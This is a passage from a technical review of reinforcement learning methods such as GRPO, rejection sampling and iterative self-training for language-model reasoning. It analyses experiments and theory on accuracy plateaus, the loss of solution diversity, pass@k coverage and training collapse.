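| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on incorrect rollouts produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 on MATH and did not lower pass@256. Training only on correct rollouts lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and the resulting model already scored below the starting model at four attempts. Entropy fell fast with correct rollouts only, fell more slowly with GRPO, and stayed near its original level with incorrect rollouts only. The AIME columns are weaker evidence because the set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

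Penalizing a model's mistakes makes them less probable and shifts that probability to outputs that were already likely. This works well for a model that starts at 63%. In a second, extreme case from the same paper, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its built-in "thinking" mode switched off. Training on mistakes alone brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking switched on, whereas training on correct rollouts alone brought no improvement. The model already had the skill before this training. I don't expect the result to carry over to problems the model almost never solves, because there the likely alternatives to a wrong path are other wrong paths.

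### Rejection sampling compared with GRPO

Training on wrong paths as well as correct ones added little in one comparison. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO, which uses both, with online rejection sampling, which uses only correct paths, drawing four rollouts per problem. Plain rejection sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. Adding GRPO's ratio and clipping raised it to 56.1%, and GRPO itself reached 56.3%.

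In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models with GRPO on 1,800 GSM8K problems, setting every negative advantage to zero.

| Accuracy in % | Start | Correct paths only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three benchmarks | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, three benchmarks | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
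| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 61.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 41.5 | 35.6 | 50.9 |

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. The results for their smallest model support that, but removing negative feedback lowered the larger Qwen model's GSM8K score by only 0.4 points.

These are single-attempt scores, which don't reflect most of the loss of variety. In the runs by Xiong and colleagues, rejection sampling, which trains only on correct paths, improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, so a short run would have favoured it. Its entropy then bottomed out, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it.

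The gap was much wider when Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained models to pick the correct program. GRPO beat rejection sampling by about 12.6 points at every size they tried, and at the larger sizes the reward under rejection sampling flattened or fell during training. Random picks are right 32% of the time on this task, so many of the "correct" reasoning paths are probably lucky guesses. GRPO at least penalizes guesses that turn out wrong. It also used nearly three times as much compute per step at 14 billion parameters.

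Negative samples can also do harm. When Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with a plain policy gradient, using rewards of +1 and −1 and no group mean, the biggest improvement came from dropping problems on which every rollout was wrong. They think GRPO succeeds mainly because it ignores such problems automatically. I don't think this fully explains GRPO's success, because subtracting the group mean also zeroes out those problems, and in their tests that change alone did not help. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the result from Zhu and colleagues, whose run on incorrect rollouts penalized all-wrong groups as well. The starting model may explain the difference, since a weak model has more all-wrong groups and fewer good alternatives to its wrong answers.

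### DeepSeek-R1 and practice in 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* made GRPO widely known in January 2025, a year after the method was introduced. The paper's main experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pre-trained model, without human-written solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. Each update used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the reasoning paths grew far longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches within a single path.

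DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main DeepSeek-R1 model, the developers therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning in two stages, with a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning in between.

Shi and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO as the predominant way to do RLVR, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the emerging standard for training agents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it to train separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding. A single model then learns their skills by imitating them on text it generates itself. The name GRPO now covers a family of variants. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, keeps the group mean but drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops the drift penalty, because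 the second copy of the model that the penalty requires would not fit in memory.

The scale has changed more than the algorithm. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes updates that each use 1,568 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of roughly 25,000 rollouts and about three billion tokens. The system discards a problem's group of rollouts if they are all right or all wrong. For the larger of two models, reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million and raised the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. Besides pass-or-fail grading, a grader compares the solutions within a group for quality. Sampling is also less strictly online than in the textbook version. To keep the hardware busy, the system interrupts unfinished rollouts when it has enough for an update and resumes them afterwards, so several versions of the model may have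 written parts of the same rollout.

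## What happens over successive rounds

"Plateau" can refer to several changes in a self-trained model. Its test accuracy can stop rising, its correct solutions can become less varied, and its coverage can fall, meaning that it solves fewer problems even with many attempts at each. These changes don't have to happen together. In the GSM8K comparison described earlier, variety fell sharply while coverage barely changed.

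Researchers who measured models round by round mostly found that accuracy levels off within about five rounds and that variety falls. The evidence on coverage is mixed.

### Were the newly solved problems already within reach?

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran the loop on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The first round fine-tuned each model on the correct responses in the dataset. In every later round, the model wrote 50 attempts per training problem, and training continued from the latest model instead of restarting. One version fine-tuned on correct attempts, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts, and a third alternated between the two methods.

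| Accuracy in %, first round → best later round | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 | 73.4 → 79.9 | 75.4 → 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 72.8 | 66.4 → 73.3 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 17.6 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the method and round that scored best on the test itself. After four or five rounds, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly. ReST-EM had stopped improving even sooner on programming.

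Wu and colleagues then asked whether the later models had learned to solve harder problems. For Mistral 7B, they collected the test problems that a later model solved by greedy decoding but the first-round model did not. They gave the first-round model up to 64 random attempts at each problem, and it solved nearly all of them at least once.

The first-round model's near-perfect score in 64 attempts implies that it must have already gotten most of the newly solved problems right at least a few percent of the time. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt succeeds at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time, but with a 1% chance it succeeds only 47% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that later rounds mainly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce. One of their examples asks how many grams of chips someone can eat from a 300-gram bag.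 The model's greedy answer in the first two rounds was 1,050, though its random attempts included the right answer, 48.

The CommonsenseQA part of this test shows very little, because each question has five options and a program guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one within 64 tries. The other three datasets are much better evidence, but the test covers only problems the model gained. It leaves out problems that the first-round model could solve and the later model could not, so the result doesn't show whether coverage fell.

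### Falling variety and transfer to harder problems

To measure variety, Wu and colleagues drew 50 samples per problem after each round. One of their measures, distinct equations, is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. Suppose two solutions to the cups problem count all the cups and one counts per box. The three solutions contain six equations, four of them different, so the score is 0.67. If all three count all the cups, the score is 0.33. The other two measures compare short word sequences and the overall meaning of the solutions.

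All three measures fell over the rounds, for all three versions of the loop. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning did.

Distinct equations exaggerates the fall because the score can drop simply when there are more solutions to compare. With ten times as many solutions in the same proportions, the first cups example would have four different equations out of 60, or 0.07, even though the model's habits hadn't changed. A model that gets more answers right can therefore score lower on its correct solutions. But this can't explain the whole result, because variety also fell among incorrect solutions, even though they became rarer as accuracy rose, which should have raised their score. The measure of meaning also fell, and it avoids this problem by averaging over pairs of solutions.

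Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on GSM8K helped with the harder algebra problems in MATH. Fine-tuning on correct paths and the alternating version both lowered accuracy on these problems. DPO raised it, but widened the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels. They took this to mean the model was fitting easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the gap can widen even when the model improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the relative gap would grow from 75% to 80%.

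The decline on MATH algebra may also depend on model size. With the alternating version, LLaMA 2 70B became more accurate on the harder problems, but its GSM8K accuracy still declined after the fourth round, and variety still fell.

### Nine rounds on MATH

Zeng and colleagues followed Mistral 7B for longer, through nine rounds of 500 training steps each. They first fine-tuned it for one pass on human solutions, then sampled 32 responses per problem in each round at a temperature of 1. They tracked distinct equations among correct solutions and Pass@K-S, the share of problems for which K attempts include at least S different correct responses. Pass@32-1 is ordinary pass@32, while Pass@32-4 requires at least four different correct responses.

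Pass@K-S depends on both accuracy and variety. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it gets at least four of 32 attempts right 40% of the time. At a 20% chance per attempt, it does so 91% of the time. Pass@32-4 can therefore rise a lot without the model using any new method, as long as the correct responses differ in wording.

In the run that filtered on final answers alone, greedy accuracy rose throughout, but by less and less. The number of distinct equations dropped sharply. Pass@K-S rose at first and then fell. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, shrank while accuracy was still rising and ended close to that of a model trained only on human solutions.

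Zeng and colleagues also tracked how well the reward ranked the samples, by checking whether the top-ranked ones were all correct. The ranking kept improving on MATH. They concluded that the shrinking supply of new correct solutions was the likely bottleneck, and then adjusted the sampling temperature from round to round.

A second run added a reward model that scores each step of a solution. To label the steps for its training data, a fine-tuned model wrote eight continuations from each one. With this reward model, the fall in distinct equations largely disappeared. The main experiments, which drew 64 samples per problem, give figures for several versions of the loop on 500 MATH problems:

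| Mistral 7B on MATH, scores in % | One attempt | At least one correct in 32 | At least four different correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| ReST-EM | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Continuing from the latest model, new optimizer each round | 24.2 | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| Online (optimizer carried over too) | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Online, with step-level reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |

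Without the reward model, online training raised accuracy by 6 points and lowered coverage by 3.6 points. The share of problems with four different correct responses still rose by 7 points, which is consistent with the model becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve while losing some rare successes. But the loss of coverage amounts to 18 problems, and it disappeared when the optimizer started afresh each round, so the loop does not inevitably reduce coverage, at least for this model at 32 attempts.

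Zeng and colleagues suggest that the reward model helped because filtering on answers alone favours uniform solutions, while step scores favour good ones of different kinds. Some of the extra variety may also have come from well-reasoned paths with wrong answers, which an answer check would have removed. Their formula gives each path 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, adds the score of its weakest step, which lies between −1 and 1, and keeps the path if the total is above zero. Nearly every correct path passes this filter, as does any path with a wrong answer whose steps all have positive scores.

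### Five rounds with stricter checking

In a more recent experiment, accuracy also stalled when the filter checked only answers. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K for five rounds, with eight samples per problem. One run kept a random solution to each problem, right or wrong. Another kept every solution with the right answer. In a third, the filter also recomputed the arithmetic and looked for contradictory values or impossible quantities, such as a negative number of people.

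| GSM8K accuracy in % | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Right answer and step checks | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

The answer check prevented a real decline, but accuracy still plateaued. The drop from 86.6% to 85.8% is small enough to be noise, since repeated tests of the same model varied by one or two points. Accuracy on MATH problems, which were not in the training data, followed a similar pattern. It started at 45.5% and finished at 41.4% without a filter, 46.2% with the answer check and 51.2% with the step checks.

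Zhang attributes the plateau to lucky guesses, because the step checks rejected about 34% of the solutions with right answers. That share is surprisingly large, since Brown and colleagues found few unsound solutions when they checked GSM8K paths by hand. The checks rely on simple text matching, so they probably rejected many sound solutions too. The gain could still be real, but it might come partly from preferring solutions that set out their arithmetic clearly.

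Some of the improvement in both filtered runs may also come from the model learning to finish within the token limit. It had at most 1,536 tokens per training attempt and 2,048 at test time, which is tight for a model built to write long reasoning.

### Rise and collapse

In some runs, performance collapses instead of levelling off. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on competitive programming problems using REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, with unit tests as the verifier and 16 attempts per problem. In one run of 200 updates, the success rate climbed from 25% to 81% within about 50 updates and then fell to nearly zero.

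Lin then ran chains of ten blocks with 20 updates each. Over five chains, the 7B model finished at an average of 11.8% and a 3B model at 4.9%. Switching the 7B model to GRPO raised its average to 20.7%, but the drop from the highest reading in a block to the last shrank only slightly, from 17.6 points to 16.5.

Most of the drop within a block could come from the way Lin measured it. Each reading during training is the share of 16 attempts that pass on one randomly drawn problem, so an easy problem can look like a peak and a hard one like a collapse. If training had no effect and success rates on the drawn problems were spread evenly from 0% to 36%, the highest of 20 readings would average about 34% and the last would average 18%. The actual averages for the 7B model under REINFORCE were 34.3% and 16.6%.

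The 200-update run is harder to explain this way, because its decline lasted much longer. But Lin restarted training from different points in that run. Over the 20 updates after each restart, the model from update 50, near the peak, averaged 27%, while the supposedly collapsed model from update 150 averaged 24%.

Results on separate problems are also inconsistent. On one set, the 7B model's score fell from 25.0% before training to 12.3% after five blocks, far below the 37.7% scored by an untrained 32B model. On another set, the trained 7B model scored 41.5%, ahead of the same 32B model at 34.2%.

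Lin does not claim that the pattern holds for other models, algorithms or tasks. The only evidence from another model family is one 20-update run on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a strong counterexample to any general rule, since its accuracy was much higher at the end of a far longer run than at the start.

The evidence of collapse is better when the reward doesn't depend on the true answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares training on correct answers with training that rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. Majority voting did equally well at first and then collapsed. Changing the settings mostly changed when the collapse happened, and even the most stable runs failed after about 1,000 steps. The collapse is not surprising, because a model can earn the majority-vote reward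 by giving the same wrong answer every time.

Systems that generate their own practice problems can also decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero, an earlier system of this kind, scored 49.1% on a set of mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% after five. Its problems lacked variety, as did its solutions. A version that penalized problems for resembling earlier ones or testing the same skills kept improving and reached 52.6%.

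### Why one model stalls and another keeps improving

A model can also plateau because of what it lacks at the start. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same reinforcement learning setup on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per problem, Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%.

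Qwen's improvement took off around step 30, when its answers became much longer. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four habits in the models' reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before training. To test whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model they had told to use particular habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the examples instead contained empty reasoning or placeholder tokens of the same length, so extra text alone didn't help.

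Surprisingly, Llama improved just as much after fine-tuning on examples that had the right habits but wrong final answers as it did after fine-tuning on examples with correct answers. This makes sense if the examples taught it how to search, since the verifier then rewarded the searches that succeeded. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards less common.

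Training on text from outside the game also helped. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web text that showed the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite it, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved on Countdown about as much as the smaller Qwen model did. Similar text with few of these habits gave little benefit.

These experiments are good evidence that the starting model's habits can limit later improvement. They don't show that the same four habits matter everywhere, because Countdown rewards trying combinations and checking the result. The remedy also came from outside the self-training loop, since stronger models wrote or rewrote the extra training text. Counting habits by their wording can mislead. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.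 It was still checking its work, but it used fewer words that a classifier could recognize as checking.

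## Why the loop favours paths that are already common

A verifier gives a common correct path and a rare one the same score, yet the variety of paths fell in most of the experiments that tracked it. The reward does not require this fall, since a model that always writes the same correct solution earns exactly as much as one that spreads its probability evenly over many correct solutions (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*). The explanation has to lie in how training samples paths, how it updates the model, and what different problems have in common.

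### What exact filtering would do

Take the cups problem again, with probability 0.5 on counting all the cups, 0.1 on counting per box and 0.4 on the wrong path. Suppose the loop had unlimited samples and fine-tuning matched the kept paths perfectly, as in the exact version of ReST-EM that Singh and colleagues describe. The ratio between the two correct solutions is 5 to 1 before and after, and the same holds for any two correct paths a and b, because filtering divides both probabilities by the success rate S:

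[p(a)/S] / [p(b)/S] = p(a) / p(b)

Exact filtering removes wrong paths and leaves the balance among correct ones alone.

It would also finish in one round, because removing the wrong path brings S to 1 and leaves nothing for a second round to remove. If the model learned every problem separately, one round would bring it to 100% on every training problem it could solve at all and teach it nothing about any other problem.

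In practice, loops keep improving for several rounds. Some of the later progress on training problems is luck, because a new round of sampling can solve a problem that the last one missed, and some comes from making up for imperfect fitting in earlier rounds. But test problems never enter the training data, so every gain on them is transfer from other problems. This transfer can also do damage, and it strongly affects variety.

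### Rare paths drop out of finite samples

The pass@k formula also gives the chance that a particular path appears at least once in a sample. With 32 samples, a correct path with probability 0.02 appears in about 48% of rounds, and one with probability 0.001 appears in about 3%. If a model has a hundred rare solutions to a problem, each with probability 0.001, they make up a tenth of its output, but on average only about three of them will enter the training set.

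These losses accumulate. In an extreme case, the model always solves the problem, draws 32 paths per round, and then matches their frequencies exactly. A solution that isn't drawn in one round never returns. One that starts with a 2% share has about an 81% chance of disappearing within five rounds, through chance alone. In the runs where it survives, its share averages about 11% by then, so the average over all runs is still 2%. Eventually only one solution is left, and each solution's chance of being that one equals its starting share.

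Population geneticists call this drift, and use the same calculation, the Wright–Fisher model, for gene variants that give no advantage. With 32 samples per round, the chance that two samples show different solutions falls on average by 1/32 of its value each round, so it halves in about 22 rounds. With eight samples, it halves in about five. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives a continuous version of the calculation for training on small batches, in which the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

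Language models should lose solutions more slowly than this calculation implies. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model, which still gives the missing solution some probability, and training on one solution also raises the probability of similar ones. The calculation also makes sense only for groups of paths that share a method, because almost every long path is unique word for word and losing one matters only if its method is lost too.

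In GRPO, a correct path that misses the sample can lose probability in the same update, because the sampled correct paths take probability from everything else. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often an update changes the model without having seen a given rare set of solutions. If S is the success rate, s is the total probability of the rare solutions and N is the number of rollouts, the chance is

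(1 − s)^N − (S − s)^N − (1 − S)^N

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses a rare solution. The other two subtract the groups that are all correct or all wrong, since those produce no update in GRPO. For the per-box solution to the cups problem, with S = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the chance of an update without the rare solution is 40% with two rollouts, 57% with four, 43% with eight and 3% with 32. The chance is highest for mid-sized groups because very small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare solution.

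Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The last column shows how much training reduced the probability of a fixed set of correct solutions that were already rare. Higher numbers mean a larger drop.

| Rollouts per problem | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Loss on rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
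| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@256 was lowest with groups of eight rollouts, a common choice, and ended above the starting model's score with groups of two. The pattern fits the formula, but the formula can't predict which group size will be worst for a real model, because S and s differ between problems and change during training. Groups of two also produced the smallest gain in pass@1, so they may have preserved rare solutions partly by changing the model less.

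### Do common paths also get larger updates?

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, attribute the loss of diversity to two biases. In their setup, the starting model writes N paths, and each correct path among them gets a reward of 1. Every other path gets 0, including correct ones that the model didn't happen to write. Training then finds the policy that best balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the result is

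p_new(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

The first proposition, selection bias, is that training is more likely to raise a correct path's probability if that probability was already high. The proof is the sampling argument above. The path gains probability if it appears at least once in N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

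The other proposition, reinforcement bias, assumes that every correct path gets its reward, and each then gains probability in proportion to what it already had. With β = 1, the probability of counting all the cups rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which is five times the gain for counting per box, from 0.10 to 0.13.

Gains in proportion to probability leave the ratio at 5 to 1, although Gai and colleagues present them as a further cause of collapse. Their measure of diversity doesn't change either, because it depends only on how the correct paths divide their combined probability. The total entropy can fall, but only because wrong paths are disappearing. In this setup, all the loss of diversity among correct paths comes from selection. If the sample contains the common solution but misses the per-box one, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.05, and the ratio rises to nearly 14 to 1. Gai and colleagues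 propose a training method that gives less probable correct paths a larger reward, but it would counteract this only for paths that appear in the sample.

Whether real updates preserve the ratio depends on the update rule, and theorists have reached opposite conclusions about GRPO. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which each type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. With reasoning paths as the types, this gives

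rate of change of log [p(a)/p(b)] = fitness of a − fitness of b

GRPO gives all correct rollouts in a group the same advantage, so for two correct paths the right-hand side is zero and only sampling noise changes their ratio. For STaR, they derive a fitness that rises with a path's current share, so the most common correct path takes over. The result for exact filtering was different because fine-tuning was assumed to stop once the model matches the kept paths, whereas in their equation the push towards the more common path continues. STaR as Zelikman and colleagues ran it favours the common path even more strongly because it uses greedy decoding.

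Lochab and colleagues conclude that GRPO also widens the gap. In their analysis, each path has its own raw score, and every correct rollout pushes up the score of the path it used. A path that comes up five times as often gets five times the push. Because probabilities depend exponentially on raw scores, unequal pushes to two paths, a and b, change the ratio of their probabilities. On average, the log of p(a)/p(b) grows at each update by an amount proportional to p(a) − p(b), so the more common path's lead tends to grow. Once a path's probability falls far below one over the group size, it almost never appears in a group, so its score almost never gets a direct push up.

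The effect can be large even without sampling noise. If you follow the exact gradient of the success rate on the cups problem in tiny steps, with one raw score per path, the ratio grows from 5 to 1 to about 33 to 1 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. The probability of counting per box falls from 10% to about 3%, even though that method is correct.

The two calculations disagree because they hold different things fixed. The replicator version corresponds to natural policy gradient, an update that corrects for how often each path comes up. Ordinary training software doesn't make that correction, which favours Lochab and colleagues' version. But their version doesn't match a language model exactly either, because the model's paths share parameters instead of having separate scores. Reinforcing one solution can therefore help another that resembles it. Lochab and colleagues confirmed their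 mechanism in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where the output that started with the highest probability ended with nearly all of it. When all outputs started equal, an arbitrary one became dominant.

### Strategies shared between problems

Pass@k can fall even when each problem has only one solution, so competition between correct solutions can't be the whole explanation. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes and accepted only one sequence of moves for each, the shortest path. Pass@k at large k still fell during training. By the end of ordinary GRPO training, one attempt solved 65.6% to 75.8% of the mazes, depending on the group size, and 256 attempts solved only 67.3% to 76.9%. The model had become almost deterministic, so more attempts rarely helped on the mazes it got wrong.

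Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains such losses with a model in which problems compete through strategies they share. The policy gives each strategy a weight, which is the probability of picking that strategy for any problem. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. Let f be a strategy's success rate averaged over all problems, and let τ measure the amount of training. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(τf), then rescales the weights to sum to one. This solves the replicator equation with strategies as the types and f as their fitness.

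Suppose there are 100 problems. Strategy A always solves 60 of them, strategy B always solves 10 others, and neither solves the remaining 30. The starting weights are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Pass@1 is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45. With 64 attempts, the model is almost certain to try both strategies, so pass@64 is 0.70. At τ = 10, the weights are multiplied by e^6 ≈ 403 and e^1 ≈ 2.7, which leaves B with 0.3%:

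| τ | Weight of B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At τ = 10, the trained model outperforms the starting model with one or two attempts per problem but falls behind with three or more. Most of the gain in pass@1 comes before τ = 5, when pass@64 has barely changed. Training from τ = 5 to τ = 10 adds less than 0.02 to pass@1 and lowers pass@64 by 0.07.

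Rejection sampling has the same effect in this model. Exact filtering preserves the ratio between correct paths on any single problem, but A solves more problems, so it supplies more of the training set. In the first round, A contributes 60 × 0.7 = 42 kept examples for every 10 × 0.3 = 3 from B, which moves the ratio of A to B from 7:3 to 14:1. Each round multiplies the ratio by six, so after three rounds B's weight is 0.2%.

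The outcome depends heavily on how training weights the problems. If every solved problem supplied the same total weight of examples, as it would if training maximized the sum of log S exactly, A would supply 60 parts and B 10. The weights would then settle at 6/7 and 1/7, with pass@1 at 0.53 and pass@64 still at 0.70. ReST-EM's cap on correct samples per problem moves training in this direction, which may help explain why Singh and colleagues saw pass@k rise at every k they tested. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help B here. If w is A's weight, the success rates on the two kinds of solvable problems are w and 1 − w, which give the same standard deviation.

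### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu defines a free lunch as a change in the strategy weights that raises the success rate (pass@1) on at least one problem and lowers it on none. Liu proves that no free lunch exists under exclusive specialization, meaning that every strategy has some problems that only it can solve. Because the weights sum to one, raising one strategy's weight lowers another's, and the model then does worse on the problems that only the other strategy can solve.

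More generally, there is no free lunch if and only if some choice of positive weights for the problems gives every strategy the same score. A strategy's score is the sum, over all problems, of the problem's weight times the strategy's chance of solving it. In the example, a weight of 1 on each of A's problems and 6 on each of B's gives both strategies a score of 60.

A loss on some problem doesn't necessarily lower the average. To prove that the starting model has the higher pass@k at large k, Liu also assumes that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the starting model's pass@1. Strategy B meets this condition because it solves 10% of problems and the starting pass@1 is 45%. If a stronger strategy also had some chance of solving the hardest problems, training could raise pass@1 without any crossover.

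The theorem fails when one strategy dominates, meaning that it does at least as well as every other strategy on every problem. Moving all the weight to it then hurts nothing. It can also fail when each strategy is the best at something. Liu gives an example with three problems:

| Chance of success | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
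| Problem 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Here, if 60% of the weight added to the third strategy comes from the first and 40% from the second, success on the first problem stays the same and success on the other two rises. The third strategy can replace the two specialists because it is good enough at all three problems.

If the model learns each problem separately, improving on one does not make it worse at another. Liu proves that if training also follows the exact gradient, no problem's success rate falls and the starting model never outperforms the trained one. When the gradient is estimated from finite groups of rollouts, chance can still lower a success rate temporarily.

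### How realistic the assumptions are

There is good evidence that problems interfere with each other. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) observe in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem the model has never solved. If problems were independent, the model would keep behaving like the starting model on these unsolved problems, and over a whole run it should solve at least as many problems as the starting model would with the same number of samples.

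They tested this by counting every training problem that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B solved at any point during training. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but eventually fell behind the starting models, which had kept sampling without further training. The trained models also produced fewer different answers, even on problems they had not yet solved. A model that tries fewer different answers is less likely to find the right one, although the drop on unsolved problems was not itself a loss of correct strategies, since all of those answers were wrong.

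In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked at the interference more directly. To first order, an update on one path changes the log-probability of another by the product of the learning rate, the advantage and the dot product of the two paths' gradients. Computing those dot products for a large model takes too much compute, so they tracked the log-probabilities instead. They collected four solutions per training problem from the starting model, then trained it with RLVR and measured how likely it still was to write the correct ones.

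These correct solutions became less likely as training went on. Exact filtering would have made them all more likely, so training did not simply remove wrong paths. Part of the fall could come from a change of wording, since a model that adopts a new format gives less probability to text in the old one even if it keeps the method. Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that greater interference went with a greater fall in pass@128 on four benchmarks. Both tend to grow with training time, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

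Shared strategies would also explain why problems that start out equally difficult, like the two AIME problems Yang describes, can end up differing widely in difficulty. Two such problems can depend on different strategies, and training can make one strategy more common and the other less common.

Exclusive specialization is much harder to defend. Liu's appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which contradicts the main text's definition of exclusivity. The theorem still holds because the proof for exclusive strategies doesn't use that assumption, and Liu also has a version that allows strategies a small chance of solving each other's problems. But if ten strategies each solve their own problems half the time, that version requires every other strategy to solve those problems less than about 2.8% of the time. In school mathematics, where algebra and trying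 every case often both work, many strategies probably overlap more than that. Liu's only check against a real model uses published pass@k scores, which can't show whether the model's strategies specialize.

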